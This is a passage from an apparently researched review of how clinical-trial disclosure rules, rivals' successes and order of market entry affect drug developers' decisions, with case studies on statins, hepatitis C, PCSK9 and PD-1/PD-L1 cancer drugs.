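These results concern starting trials, but disclosure is also linked to abandoning them. *Do firms respond to peer disclosures?* (Capkun, Lou and colleagues, 2023) found that firms were more likely to abandon ongoing trials when more of their peers had disclosed results from closely related trials. HEC Paris notes that the firms may have seen a crowded market, unfavourable results or both. The finding therefore doesn't show whether firms quit because competition discouraged them or because they learned that their own projects were less feasible.

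### The 2007 disclosure law

A change in the law can help separate the effect of disclosing results from the effect of the results themselves. In 2007, Congress required companies to post detailed results for many trials beyond Phase I. *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) followed 6,537 drug projects between 2002 and 2012 to see whether more of them stopped because of the new requirement.

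The financial crisis began soon afterwards, so simply comparing the years before and after 2007 could be misleading. Hsu and colleagues compared diseases instead. Since 2004, leading medical journals had required researchers to register their trials before submitting papers, so universities had already made much of their work public. The law should therefore have revealed more about diseases for which companies ran most of the trials.

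Suspensions rose more in those diseases. For each 20-percentage-point increase in companies' share of trials, the yearly suspension rate rose by about half a percentage point, or 4.9% of its average of 11%. The number of new Phase II and III projects fell by 6.5%. Hsu and colleagues counted a project as suspended if its developer announced a halt or, in Phases II and III, gave no update for more than five years. Counting only announced halts gave similar results.

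They attribute the increase mainly to learning from failures, and find it was larger among firms short of money. Their evidence is how firms responded when rivals suspended projects for the same disease at the same phase. Before the law, one such suspension, compared with none, lowered a firm's own chance of suspending a project the next year by about 2.4 percentage points, presumably because it left a larger market. After the law, the estimated effect was an increase of about 0.5 points.

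The change is large, but the final figure is close to zero. On average, the law seems to have stopped firms from taking encouragement from a rival's exit, without making them clearly more likely to quit in response. The increase was larger for firms with few recent successes, at about 1.5 points.

Rivals' advances to the next phase had no clear effect overall. Hsu and colleagues suggest that successes were too rare to matter, citing a success rate of 4%, though Chancellor's figures for individual phases are much higher. When Hsu and colleagues separated rivals by their recent record, they found that after the law, advances by the less successful ones made firms more likely to suspend projects. Zhang found that weak rivals encouraged investment, but they did so by starting early trials, which threaten a competitor less than passing Phase II does.

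The 2007 law may not have worked by revealing failures. It did not require results for drugs that the FDA never approved, as Cunningham and colleagues explain, and most failed drugs are never approved. Regulators also imposed no fines in the law's first seven years, according to HEC Paris. Companies may still have disclosed more than they had to, and Hsu and colleagues show a sharp rise in detailed reports. The comparison between diseases is also less reliable than it looks. The journals required registration but not results, and Cunningham and colleagues found that between 2010 and 2016, universities and other non-industry sponsors reported only about 20% of their Phase II trials within two years, a far smaller share than companies did.

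### The 2017 rule and the slowdown that followed

The Final Rule, an FDA regulation that took effect in January 2017, extended the requirement to report trial results to unapproved drugs. The share of companies' completed Phase II trials with results reported within 24 months rose from 68% to 78%. The share rose from 60% to 75% for unsuccessful trials and from 85% to 92% for successful ones.

Companies' own work slowed at the same time. The median Phase II trial took about 900 days, up from about 700. Companies followed less than 50% of Phase I trials with another trial of the same drug within a year, compared with nearly 70% before the rule. Cancer trials had fewer than four active sites on average after two years, down from about eight.

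Cunningham and colleagues argue that companies were waiting for each other's results. Rising costs or new trial methods could also have slowed them. The slowdown began before 2017. Companies may have been preparing for the rule, which the government had announced in 2014, but the slowdown could also have had a cause unrelated to the rule. The pattern remained when the data ended in March 2020, which rules out COVID-19 as the cause.

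Comparing sponsors gives better evidence. Non-industry sponsors raised their two-year reporting rate from about 20% to about 60%, but their trials hardly slowed, so the paperwork alone probably did not cause the delay.

Companies also slowed down more when more results from related trials were pending. Among cancer trials that began in 2017 or later, a doubling of the number of related trials that had finished but not reported was associated with a drop of about 0.35 percentage points in the monthly chance of completion, which averaged 1.8%. Trials that began earlier did not show this pattern.

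Cunningham and colleagues mention that some of the delay could come from companies finishing trials late to keep their results secret, since the reporting deadline runs from the end of a trial. Secrecy cannot easily explain why companies also took longer to begin the next trial after Phase I, so that delay is stronger evidence of waiting.

### Waiting and discouragement

A firm may wait to learn whether the technology works or to see whether a rival takes the market. Cunningham and colleagues model both reasons. Suppose a trial costs 20, has a 30% chance of success and pays 100 if it succeeds. A rival is running its own trial, and waiting for the rival's result would reduce the value of the firm's project by 10%. The numbers are invented, but the calculations follow the model.

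| | Waiting to learn | Waiting to see whether the market is taken |
|---|---|---|
| Technical link | 50% chance that both trials must have the same result | None |
| Payoff to each firm if both succeed | 100 | 20 |
| Value of starting now | 10 | 2.8 |
| Value of waiting for the rival's result | 12.2 | 6.3 |
| When the firm then starts | If the rival succeeds | If the rival fails |

A firm that delays a trial may be waiting for a rival to succeed or for a rival to fail, and outsiders can't tell which from the delay alone. Phase II successes with the same mechanism lead firms to start more trials, as do failures in the same therapeutic class, which suggests that both kinds of waiting occur.

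Waiting also differs from discouragement, in which the firm's project loses value. A firm that waits has found a more valuable way to pursue its project. It may still abandon the project later, but that is discouragement only if the firm stops because the rival has succeeded.

Disclosure rules affect the choice because waiting is useless if the rival hides its result. In the "waiting to learn" column, the firm should wait only if it thinks the rival is at least 32% likely to disclose. If both firms prefer to let the other go first, neither may start. Cunningham and colleagues show that full disclosure can therefore be worse for society than partial disclosure, especially when patients would benefit greatly from an earlier drug.

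### Firms that go quiet after a rival succeeds

A rival's success can also reduce what other firms disclose. *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition* (Kao, 2022) studied trials that began between 2007 and 2019 and examined how disclosure changed when competing drugs were approved after priority review, a faster FDA process for promising treatments. The exact dates of these approvals are hard to predict, which makes it easier to separate their effect from other changes in the market.

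A competitor's approval made a firm 13% less likely to report its own trial results, a figure repeated in the published version, *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics*. This is a relative fall, so a 50% chance of reporting would drop to about 44%. Kao found a decline for both stronger and weaker projects, which suggests that firms were not just hiding bad drugs. They may have feared helping competitors, comparing badly with them or weakening their own future patents. Kao gives the example of Merck, which withheld evidence of heart risks from its painkiller Vioxx because it worried about how the drug would compare with Pfizer's Celebrex.

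Capkun and colleagues similarly found that firms disclosed less when their peers had disclosed more. The effect was stronger in crowded fields, and further tests suggested that abandoned trials did not explain it.

A firm that reports nothing after a rival's approval may therefore still be working on its project, so counting zombie projects as abandoned could overstate how many firms quit because of the approval.

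### When a leader should announce its progress

A leader can use disclosure to drive a follower out, but the information may help the follower catch up. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) models this choice. The leader has an intermediate result that scores between 0 and 1, and must decide whether to pay for development. The follower will soon get its own result and face the same decision. It cannot see whether the leader has continued, but disclosure carries a small cost that only a leader planning to continue would pay. Disclosure therefore proves to the follower that the leader will continue.

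Suppose development costs 0.6, each firm keeps 80% of its product's value if both finish, and disclosure lets a follower with a worse result close half the gap. Gill's model then gives three outcomes.

| Leader's result | Leader's decision |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Abandon the project |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Continue and announce the result |
| Above 2/3 | Continue and keep the result secret |

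A follower that hears nothing thinks the leader is equally likely to have quit or to be continuing with an excellent result. It will continue if its own result is at least 1/3. After an announcement, it knows it will face competition and needs a result of at least 1/2 to continue.

A follower with a result of 0.4 would continue if the leader disclosed nothing. If the leader announces a result of 0.5, the follower can improve its own to 0.45, but this is not enough and it quits. A follower with a result of 0.2 would quit without any disclosure, but if the leader announces 0.9, it can improve its result to 0.55 and stays in the race. A leader with a very good result is therefore better off hiding it.

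Whether the leader benefits from disclosing its results depends on development costs and the intensity of competition. If development is cheap enough, the follower will continue regardless, so the leader gains nothing by disclosing. If competition is intense and costs are moderate, the follower assumes that a silent leader is continuing, so the leader can stay silent. When costs are high, a leader that continues can announce any result, because the follower will be deterred even if it learns from that result.

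Gill suggests that Boeing may have used disclosure in this way. In January 2003, Boeing gave a new aircraft the development name 7E7, which it said "signals the company's commitment" to building the plane. The aircraft was not due to enter service for more than five years. Starting a clinical trial is also an expensive commitment, which may help explain Zhang's finding that firms are deterred when strong rivals start trials.

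## How much of the market is left for later drugs

A later drug's yearly revenue is the number of patients who take drugs in its class (those that treat the same disease through the same mechanism), times its share of those patients, times its yearly price per patient. If a class has a million patients and the first drug costs $5,000 a year, a second drug that is taken by 34% of them and priced 26% lower will bring in about $1.26 billion a year. Both percentages come from studies of real launches.

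A rival's success can increase the number of patients. In a study of US ulcer drugs, *The Roles of Marketing, Product Quality, and Price Competition*, Berndt, Bui and colleagues (1996) found that marketing which enlarged the whole market kept nearly all of its effect over time, while marketing aimed at taking sales from competitors lost 40% of its effect each year. A later drug can therefore benefit from what the first drug's maker spent persuading doctors to treat the disease.

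Later drugs usually sell for less. *The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development* (DiMasi and Paquette, 2004) cites an analysis of 20 drugs that joined existing US classes between 1995 and 1999, in which 80% launched below the price of the most expensive drug in the class. The average discount was 26%, not counting some of the rebates that insurers negotiate. The gap looks much larger in Britain, where *Trends in the costs of drugs launched in the UK* reports an average launch price for 28 days of treatment of £768 for a drug with a new mechanism and £151 for a follow-on drug. But within single diseases, the difference was statistically significant only for asthma and schizophrenia. Much of the overall gap is therefore probably due to drugs with new mechanisms being more common in expensive areas such as cancer.

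### Why one patent rarely closes a class

A drug patent usually covers one molecule and its close chemical relatives, so a competitor can patent a different molecule that acts on the same target. Broader claims are hard to defend. Amgen tried to claim every antibody that blocks PCSK9, a cholesterol-regulating protein, by binding to a particular part of it. The US Supreme Court ruled against Amgen in 2023 because the company had not shown others how to make all of those antibodies.

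Developers tend to apply for patents on later drugs before the FDA approves the first drug in the class. They did so for every later drug in classes that opened between 2005 and 2011, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *First-in-Class vs. Later Entrants Approval Analysis* (2015).

### Market share by order of entry

Ulcer drugs also provided some of the best-known estimates of how much a late drug loses. Tagamet became the first drug in its class in 1977, and Zantac followed in 1983 and eventually overtook it. Berndt and colleagues found that sales depended on price, order of entry and quality, including the number of approved uses and of harmful interactions with other drugs. *Order of Market Entry*, a summary of marketing research, gives a rule for estimating a later ulcer drug's share, which is to divide the first drug's share by the square root of the later drug's place in the order.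 By this rule, the second drug gets about 71% as much as the first, the third 58% and the fourth 50%.

One reason for the advantage is that doctors learn from each other's prescriptions. Berndt and Pindyck say that widespread use of a drug can reassure doctors and patients, so that it dominates the market even if it is not the safest or most effective.

*Forecasting Market Share in the United States Pharmaceutical Market* (Régnier and Ridley, 2015) has the most careful estimates of the effect of order of entry. To compare drugs of similar quality, Régnier and Ridley excluded those that US or French regulators had judged a significant advance, apart from a few borderline cases. This left 29 second entrants, 13 third entrants and 8 fourth entrants. *Pharma's first-to-market advantage* (Cha and Yu, 2014) used a much larger sample that included drugs of any quality. *Order of Entry Effect and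 Effects of Drug Relabeling* (Yan, 2018) compared first drugs with their followers soon after launch.

| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Order of Market Entry* | Share of an ulcer drug relative to the first in its market | Second 71%, third 58%, fourth 50% |
| Régnier and Ridley | Highest monthly share of prescriptions in a drug's first four years; 50 drugs | Second 34%, third 17%, fourth 12% |
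| Cha and Yu | Share of sales ten years after the first launch; 492 drugs in 131 classes | First drug 6 percentage points above an equal split |
| Yan | Share during a drug's first five years | First drug about 23 points above followers |

These results are less contradictory than they look. In a class of two drugs, a 23-point lead in market share over the follower puts the leader only 11.5 points above an equal split. The lead also changes over time. *Size and dynamics of order-of-entry effects in pharmaceutical markets* finds that it grows after launch and then slowly declines.

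Cha and Yu conclude that being fifth is not much worse than being second, but they compare each drug with an equal share of its class. That share is 50% in a class of two and 20% in a class of five. A fifth drug that matches its equal share therefore sells far less than a second drug that does so in a class with fewer drugs.

### Separating order from delay, marketing and quality

Régnier and Ridley's figures of 34%, 17% and 12% assume that each drug arrives two years after the previous one and has the average marketing budget for its order of entry. Second entrants accounted for 53% of promotional spending in their market, and third entrants for 29%. Each extra percentage point of promotional spending was associated with 0.46 points of market share, so the smaller budget alone lowers a third entrant's share by about 11 points. A third entrant that spent as much as a typical second entrant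 could therefore expect about 28% of the market.

Delay matters most for the second drug, which loses 0.9 points for each quarter after the first launch. A third drug loses only about 0.2 points for each quarter after the second. The estimates for fourth entrants are based on eight drugs, so they are of little use for crowded classes such as PD-1 cancer drugs. Régnier also worked for Novartis, but it is unclear which way that would bias the results.

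Comparing biosimilars, which are near-copies of drugs made in living cells, is another way to hold quality roughly constant. In four of six US markets, the first biosimilar kept a long-run share 8.9 to 12 percentage points above the second's, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *How Timing Shapes Biosimilar Success*. Entering early therefore appears to help even when the products are almost the same.

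Averages can be misleading when drugs in a class differ in quality. L.E.K. Consulting's *First vs. Best in Class* (2024) argues that most classes follow one of two patterns. If the later drugs offer little new, the first often keeps more than 60% of the market. The diabetes drug Januvia held 74% of a class of four, compared with 35% under a standard industry benchmark. If a later drug is clearly better, it can take most of the market. The blood thinner Eliquis, which had a safety advantage over Xarelto, did this. L.E.K. chose these examples to support its argument, so the examples show that both outcomes happen but not how often.

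L.E.K. Consulting's *When Is It Too Late?* (2025) covers 189 drugs that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2023 and that were second or later in their class. Only 22 clearly beat the sales predicted by their order of entry, and most of those were more effective or safer than the first drug. Smaller companies sold more than 40 of the 189 drugs but none of the 22. The 28 drugs that launched within two years of the first averaged about $1.12 billion in US sales in their fifth year, compared with $380 million for the other 161. Some of these sales figures are forecasts, and the comparison does not adjust for quality or for how many drugs were already on sale.

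In *What Matters Most in Biopharma Commercial Success?*, BCG consultants Schulze and Ringel tried to measure speed and quality together by studying 53 drugs in 15 classes. They say that being best used to be worth as much as being first but no longer is. According to Reuters Events' *Which Is More Important for Commercial Success*, a drug that was best in its class but launched second earned 12% less than one that was both first and best. A strong drug that launched two to five years after the first achieved 38% of the attainable value, and one that launched more than five years after achieved 17%. Reuters Events gives two incompatible figures, 8% and 60%, for the loss when a drug is first but only average, so we can't tell from its account how much the first drug gains from quality.

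### The drugs that never launched

All these estimates come from drugs that reached the market. A developer that expects a small share is more likely to quit, and its drug then never enters the data. Suppose five companies trail a successful rival. Three expect 10% of the market each and quit, while two expect 30% each and continue. If all five expectations are right, a researcher will find that later drugs win 30% each, although the five companies' average expected share was 18% when the rival succeeded.

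Cha and Yu's sample makes this problem worse because it includes only drugs that sold more than $100 million a year. It also makes lateness look less harmful than it is. A company that is far behind has reason to continue only if its drug is unusually good, so the late drugs in the data are probably better than those that companies abandoned. This may partly explain why Régnier and Ridley, who removed the outstanding drugs, found such a steep fall from second place to third.

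Sample selection can also overstate the share left for later drugs. Cha and Yu included only drugs that had had at least one competitor, so their sample leaves out any class in which every follower quit and the first drug kept the whole market.

### Whether later drugs are imitations

DiMasi and Faden (2011), in *Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D*, argue that "race" describes the development of later drugs better than "me-too", because most of these drugs were already in development when the first one won approval. Critics often use "me-too" for later drugs to mean that companies develop them after someone else has proved that the idea sells. The drug industry's US trade association paid for part of the study.

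The table shows how far later drugs had got when the FDA approved the first drug in their class. The first three rows come from DiMasi and Paquette, who examined 72 classes and 235 later drugs. The last two come from a follow-up of 40 classes by the same Tufts University centre, reported in *Competition Quickly Follows First-In-Class Approvals* (Mezher, 2015).

| When the FDA approved the first drug | Later drugs already tested in people | Already in Phase II | Already in Phase III |
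|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 17% | 3% | 3% |
| 1980–84 | 50% | 31% | 11% |
| 1995–98 | 96% | 83% | 67% |
| 1998–2011 | 66% | 60% | 42% |
| 2005–11 | 90% | 83% | 57% |

The way the researchers counted later drugs exaggerates the trend. DiMasi and Paquette note that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to approval. Their data stop in 2003, so a company that began work only after a first approval in 1997 would almost never have finished in time to be counted, while an imitator of a 1960s drug had about four decades. The 2005–11 row has the same problem, since the Tufts researchers looked at the market in 2014.

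DiMasi and Paquette reply that few companies would still want to join a class that already has several drugs. They may be right, but they are assuming that the discouragement effect is strong.

Mezher reports a different figure that avoids most of this difficulty. In 73% of the classes that opened between 2005 and 2011, at least one competitor was already in Phase III when the FDA approved the first drug. Counting drugs that arrived after 2014 could only raise that percentage for the same classes. In most of these classes, therefore, at least one rival had already spent heavily on its own drug by the first approval. These rivals were trailing developers rather than imitators, and they had more reason to finish because they had less left to spend.

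Competitors have also arrived sooner, though the gap has not shrunk steadily. According to DiMasi and Paquette, the median time from the first approval to the second fell from 10.2 years in the 1970s to 1.2 years in the late 1990s. Applied Clinical Trials reports that in the follow-up the median was 4.7 years for classes that opened between 1998 and 2004 and 2.3 years for those opened between 2005 and 2011. The journal version, *Competitive Development in Pharmacologic Classes*, gives a median of 2.7 years across 43 classes. The studies used different sets of classes, and the most recent medians are probably too low because slower competitors had not yet been approved.

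### What second place does to the decision to continue

In the earlier example of two untested drugs, a rival's success made the other company's project more valuable only if at least 58% of the payoff survived. A company that still had to spend 20 to pursue a payoff of 100 should stop if less than about 36% survived. We can estimate the surviving fraction from market shares, but only if we know what the company expected before it learned of the rival's success.

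The table shows three possibilities, assuming that profit rises in line with revenue and the class stays the same size. The top row uses the square-root rule for ulcer drugs, and the other two use Régnier and Ridley's 34%.

| What the company had expected if its drug worked | Payoff that survives at the same price | Payoff that survives at a 26% lower price |
|---|---|---|
| To launch first, with others following | 71% | 52% |
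| To be alone if the rival failed, or second if it succeeded | 54% | 43% |
| To have the class to itself | 34% | 25% |

The middle row is the most realistic, because a company usually knows that a rival is in trials. If the company's own drug works, the rival's has about a 56% chance of working too. Before news of the rival's success, the company should have expected 0.56 × 34% plus 0.44 × 100%, or about 63% of the class. It can now expect 34%, which is 54% of what it expected before.

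Only the 71% in the top row is above the break-even point. In the middle row the project loses some of its value but is still worth finishing, even at the lower price. The company should stop only if it had expected to have the only drug in the class. Even then, the decision is close at the same price, because 34% is just below the 36% threshold. If the rival's launch made the class about 8% larger than expected, the 54% would rise to the break-even point.

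Falling from second place to third is worse. Régnier and Ridley's estimates drop from 34% to 17%, so the company would keep half the payoff. In the same example, it would need to keep about 94% for a second success to encourage it.

### Statins, hepatitis C and PCSK9

Atorvastatin (Lipitor), a cholesterol-lowering statin, did far better than its order of entry would predict. The FDA approved the first statin, Mevacor, in August 1987, and Lipitor launched fifth, in January 1997. *Traversing the Valley of Death for nanotechnology-based natural products* reports that Lipitor's peak annual sales were double those of any other statin, and *Forecasting new product market potential in the pharmaceutical industry*, from Quirk's, puts its share at about half of its market.

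Chemists at Warner-Lambert first made Lipitor in 1985, two years before Mevacor's approval, so it was not a copy of a proven product either. The company considered dropping it because the other statins were so far ahead, but continued after a small early trial suggested that it lowered cholesterol more than they did. The earlier statins had left room for a better drug, and doctors could switch existing patients to it because people take statins for years.

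From late 2013, new drug combinations for hepatitis C began to cure more than 90% of patients. This left little room for a better drug, and each cure removed a patient from the market. Boehringer Ingelheim withdrew its applications for faldaprevir in 2014 and left the field, saying that newer treatments had removed the need for the drug. Bristol-Myers Squibb withdrew its US application for asunaprevir the same year because treatment was changing quickly, but kept developing another hepatitis C drug, daclatasvir. In September 2017, the month of Janssen's exit, Merck stopped developing two combinations. It cited the growing number of treatments but also its own Phase II efficacy results, so its decision is weaker evidence of strategic termination than Janssen's.

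Pfizer's reasons for halting bococizumab in November 2016 were also mixed. Its two PCSK9 rivals, Praluent and Repatha, had been on the US market for more than a year, and sales were slow because insurers restricted a treatment with a list price of about $14,000 a year. A third drug of equal quality might have won about 17% of that small market, going by Régnier and Ridley's figure, but bococizumab was worse. Its effect faded, and nearly half the patients who took it developed antibodies against it.

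Competition probably made these flaws decisive. In one of Pfizer's two large trials, which enrolled patients with higher cholesterol, those on bococizumab still had fewer heart attacks, strokes and other major cardiovascular events than those on a placebo. If bococizumab had been the only drug of its kind, it might have been worth selling.

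## Cancer immunotherapies and COVID-19 vaccines after the first approvals

Early successes with PD-1 cancer drugs and COVID-19 vaccines left little doubt that each approach worked, but later developers faced very different markets. A PD-1 drug can treat many kinds of cancer, and new patients need it every year. Most people needed only a few doses of a COVID-19 vaccine, and governments had ordered much of the supply before regulators authorised any.

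### The growth of PD-1 and PD-L1 drugs

PD-1 is a protein on T cells, immune cells that can kill tumours. When another protein, PD-L1, attaches to it, the T cell becomes less active. Many tumours carry PD-L1 and so escape attack. An antibody that blocks either protein prevents this suppression. Japan approved the first such drug, Opdivo (nivolumab), for melanoma in July 2014. The FDA approved Merck's Keytruda (pembrolizumab) that September and Opdivo in December.

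By September 2016, the FDA had approved three drugs that target PD-1 or PD-L1. The Cancer Letter's *With 20 Agents, 803 Trials, and 166,736 Patient Slots* listed 803 registered trials of 20 such drugs. The later counts in the table come from the Cancer Research Institute's yearly *PD-1 / PD-L1 Landscape* surveys, except for the last row, which comes from *PD-1 and PD-L1*, a 2023 review.

| Survey | Active trials | Increase since the previous survey |
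|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 1,502 | – |
| September 2018 | 2,250 | 50% |
| September 2019 | 2,975 | 32% |
| September 2020 | 3,674 | 23% |
| Published February 2022 | 4,897 | 33% |

Most of these trials tested drugs that had already succeeded. In 2016, the two leaders, Merck and Bristol-Myers Squibb, accounted for about 70% of the total. According to the Cancer Research Institute's *Cancer Immunotherapy Clinical Trials Continue to Grow Globally*, nearly a third of active trials in the last survey tested drugs that the FDA had not approved. That is still about 1,400 trials, but the rapid growth in the table is mainly evidence that leaders and universities were finding new uses for proven drugs.

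The number of drugs is better evidence about trailing developers. In 2017, the Cancer Research Institute found 164 drugs aimed at PD-1 or PD-L1, 50 of which had reached human trials. By April 2025, the FDA had approved 12. Oncology Pipeline's *China's 20th PD-(L)1 drug* (2025) counts 11 approved in the European Union and 20 in China, 16 of them from Chinese developers. China approved its first, Opdivo, only in June 2018.

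These figures show that many companies stayed or joined after the first approvals, but not how many quit, because a new project can replace an abandoned one in the total.

### What attracted later developers

A company whose PD-1 drug is behind its rivals' in one cancer can still be among the first to develop one for another. The Cancer Research Institute's 2019 survey found that the number of new trials had fallen in melanoma and kidney cancer, where PD-1 or PD-L1 drugs were already approved, and was growing only slowly in lung and breast cancer, while more trials were targeting rarer cancers. This is the pattern to expect if success in one cancer discourages further work there but encourages companies to try the same mechanism in others.

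Some cancers still had no approved immunotherapy years after the first approvals. Cancer Research Institute's *CRI Cancer Immunotherapy Insights + Impact* (2026) reports that anal cancer, which about 11,000 Americans develop each year, had none until the FDA approved the PD-1 drug retifanlimab in May 2025. Of the 156 FDA approvals of cancer immunotherapies from 2011 to 2025, 115 were for PD-1 or PD-L1 drugs. There were only twelve such drugs, so most of those approvals were for additional uses or new formulations.

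Combination treatments gave companies another reason to own a PD-1 drug. About 74% of the trials in the 2017 survey paired a PD-1 or PD-L1 drug with another treatment, as did 90% of the new trials in 2020. A company without its own PD-1 drug could test its cancer drug in such a combination by forming a partnership or buying a competitor's antibody at a list price of about $150,000 per patient per year. Brian Druker, a cancer researcher at Oregon Health and Science University, told The Cancer Letter that many companies expected to save money by having their own. A PD-1 drug could therefore be worth finishing even if it sold little on its own. Estimates based on order of entry leave out this benefit.

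The leaders had also removed much of the risk. Richard Pazdur, then the FDA's top cancer official, told Reuters in 2016 that the success of a few companies made similar drugs more attractive than unproven approaches (Fortune, 2016). The Cancer Letter's *In a 14:1 vote, ODAC nixes a PD-1 drug developed in China* reports his remarks at a 2019 conference, where he said that a company could simply repeat a leader's lung cancer trial, already knowing how large a benefit to look for. Followers therefore knew that the mechanism worked and had a trial design to copy.

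Competition had not lowered US prices. Pazdur observed in 2019 that the six PD-1 and PD-L1 drugs then sold in the US did not differ in price. A company with a later drug could hope to earn as much per patient as the first company did, or to win patients by charging less.

China offered a separate market, with many patients who had never taken a PD-1 drug. Trial sites there recruited about six times as fast as American ones in the 2019 survey. *A multicenter, real‐world study on effectiveness and safety* reports that more than 150 companies were involved in at least 657 Chinese trials, and describes the resulting drugs as too alike. Prices fell quickly, which gave Chinese companies more reason to seek sales in the US. Innovent, for example, cut the price of its PD-1 drug sintilimab by 64% to join the national insurance list from 2020.

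### Testing a drug once a rival is standard treatment

Innovent and its American partner, Eli Lilly, asked the FDA to approve sintilimab for lung cancer based on ORIENT-11, a trial of 397 patients in China. Adding sintilimab to chemotherapy roughly halved the risk of progression or death. But by the time the trial began in 2018, American doctors were already giving patients Keytruda with chemotherapy. In Keytruda's trial, median survival was 22 months with that combination and 10.6 months with chemotherapy alone.

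Harpreet Singh of the FDA said American investigators would not have enrolled patients in a group receiving only chemotherapy. The agency would have recommended comparing sintilimab directly with an approved drug. In February 2022, its advisers voted 14 to 1 to require further trials, and the FDA rejected the application the next month. Keytruda's success was one of several reasons for the rejection. The trial had also taken place in a single country and had not formally tested whether patients lived longer, and investigators had under-reported side effects at the two sites the FDA inspected.

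The comparison that the FDA wanted would have been much larger. To show that a drug is about as good as another, a company runs a non-inferiority trial, which has to rule out the possibility that the new drug is worse by more than a set margin. The size of the trial depends on the hazard ratio, the death rate on one treatment divided by the death rate on the other. For two equal groups, the usual 2.5% risk of a false positive and a 90% chance of detecting the effect, a standard formula gives

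deaths needed = 42/(ln R)²,

where R is the hazard ratio that the company expects. In a non-inferiority trial of two equally good drugs, R is the margin instead. The table applies the formula to three invented cases.

| Comparison | R | Deaths needed |
|---|---|---|
| New drug plus chemotherapy against chemotherapy alone; death rate 40% lower | 0.6 | About 160 |
| New drug against an equally good approved drug, ruling out a death rate 20% higher | 1.2 | About 1,260 |
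| New drug against an approved drug; death rate 30% lower | 0.7 | About 330 |

A rival's success can therefore raise a trailing developer's remaining costs as well as reduce its payoff. In the earlier example of two untested drugs, a project with 20 left to spend had a net value of about 8 if half the payoff survived. If the rival's success also raised the remaining cost above 28, the company should abandon the project.

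The biotechnology company EQRx quit for this reason. It planned to undercut expensive drugs and had licensed the PD-L1 drug sugemalimab from CStone in China. FDAnews' *EQRx Drops U.S. Plans for NSCLC Therapy* reports that the FDA asked for a non-inferiority trial against approved drugs, with survival as the main measure. In November 2022, EQRx said it saw "no commercially viable path" for the drug in lung cancer in the US, according to BioPharma Dive. This was a strategic termination, although the FDA's doubts about Chinese data also contributed. CStone continued with the drug and won European approval in 2024.

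Novartis left the PD-1 field more gradually. After its own PD-1 drug, spartalizumab, failed a Phase III melanoma trial, it licensed BeiGene's tislelizumab in a 2021 deal worth up to $2.2 billion, according to pharmaphorum's *Novartis returns PD-1 antibody rights to BeiGene*. Novartis ended the agreement in September 2023, saying that "the PD-1 inhibitor landscape has changed considerably" (Novartis, 2023). Competition is a likely reason Novartis gave up tislelizumab, but not why it moved on from spartalizumab. BeiGene took back the rights to tislelizumab and won FDA approval for it in March 2024.

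Companies have also withdrawn individual uses of drugs that they still sell. The Cancer Research Institute's 2026 report counts 44 accelerated approvals, which the FDA grants on early evidence and which require companies to confirm the benefit later. Companies had confirmed the benefit for 21 of these approvals and withdrawn eight. Giving up one use after a disappointing trial is much weaker evidence of discouragement than giving up the drug.

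### Criticism of duplication

In 2016, Pazdur asked whether money and trial patients would be better used on new targets. In *The Wild West of Checkpoint Inhibitor Development* (2021), Beaver and Pazdur described "a stampede of commercial sponsors, clinical trials and redundant development plans". They wanted companies with novel drugs to partner with the makers of approved PD-1 drugs instead of developing copies, according to Endpoints News' *Uncoordinated and redundant*. But Pink Sheet's *Rx For Immuno-Oncology Excess?* notes that the FDA cannot impose such changes by itself.

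Several cancer researchers defended the number of trials when The Cancer Letter asked them in 2016. Elizabeth Jaffee of Johns Hopkins argued that companies were testing similar drugs in different cancers and combinations, so limiting the trials would delay the discovery of new uses. Druker pointed out that more than 160,000 patients might receive promising treatments at the companies' expense. Jeff Abrams and Elad Sharon of the US National Cancer Institute said that number was a small fraction of the people who might benefit.

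The critics' strongest evidence concerns patient recruitment. Cancer Research Institute's *New Report Charts Dramatic Growth in the Global Clinical Trial Landscape* found that recruitment to combination trials had slowed by 70% in four years. The researchers suggested that this happened because newly approved drugs had changed standard treatment and trials were competing for a limited pool of volunteers. Only eight of the 803 trials in 2016 compared Opdivo and Keytruda directly. Peter Bach of Memorial Sloan Kettering explained that companies faced large risks in such trials and could charge high prices without proving that their drug was better.

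Mark Ratain of the University of Chicago thought competition would be valuable if it lowered prices. Lilly promised to sell sintilimab for 40% less than similar drugs, but the FDA is not allowed to consider price. Jorge Nieva, the only adviser to vote against requiring more trials, supported approval because the drug could reduce the cost of treatment, according to pharmaphorum's *Unswayed by a discount pledge, FDA adcomm rejects Lilly's PD-1 drug*. Whether another similar drug is wasteful therefore depends partly on whether regulators let it compete on price and what evidence they require first.

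### Drugs designed to beat Keytruda

A newer group of drugs blocks PD-1 or PD-L1 as well as VEGF, a protein that helps tumours grow blood vessels. The leading drug is ivonescimab, from the Chinese company Akeso and its American partner Summit. In a Chinese lung cancer trial, it reduced the risk of progression or death by 49% compared with Keytruda. A drug that replaced Keytruda could earn a great deal, since Keytruda's sales exceeded $31 billion in 2025, according to DelveInsight (2026).

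Large companies quickly bought rights to similar drugs. Merck, which had the most to lose, licensed one from LaNova in November 2024, according to BioWorld's *PD-1/VEGF bispecific antibodies*. Pfizer paid 3SBio $1.25 billion upfront for another in 2025, Citeline reported. Fierce Biotech's *With Summit leading the pack in PD-1xVEGF bispecifics* (2025) describes Pfizer's plans for seven trials, including one comparing its drug with Keytruda in 1,500 lung cancer patients. By early 2026, companies had registered 16 late-stage lung cancer trials of these drugs, according to Oncology Pipeline's *The relentless march of VEGF bispecifics*.

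Oncology Pipeline describes eleven of those trials, all of which compare the new drug with Keytruda or tislelizumab. These companies accepted the comparison that EQRx had found too expensive. As the earlier calculation shows, a developer that expects its drug to be clearly better can run a much smaller trial than one that expects only to match the rival, and it can expect a larger share of the market afterwards. An approved rival is therefore a greater obstacle to developing an equivalent drug than to developing a better one.

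*Akeso, Summit cancer drug confirms lung cancer survival benefit* (Gardner, 2026) reported in September that lung cancer patients taking ivonescimab had lived longer than those on Keytruda. But on 15 November, the FDA rejected the drug for a different group of lung cancer patients, whose tumours had a mutation in the EGFR gene and had worsened after earlier treatment. *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug* (Gardner, 2026) explains that ivonescimab had delayed progression in this group by more than two months compared with chemotherapy alone, but had not initially extended survival. The rejection gives other developers less reason to quit than a failure against Keytruda would have.

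### COVID-19 vaccines in trials when the first succeeded

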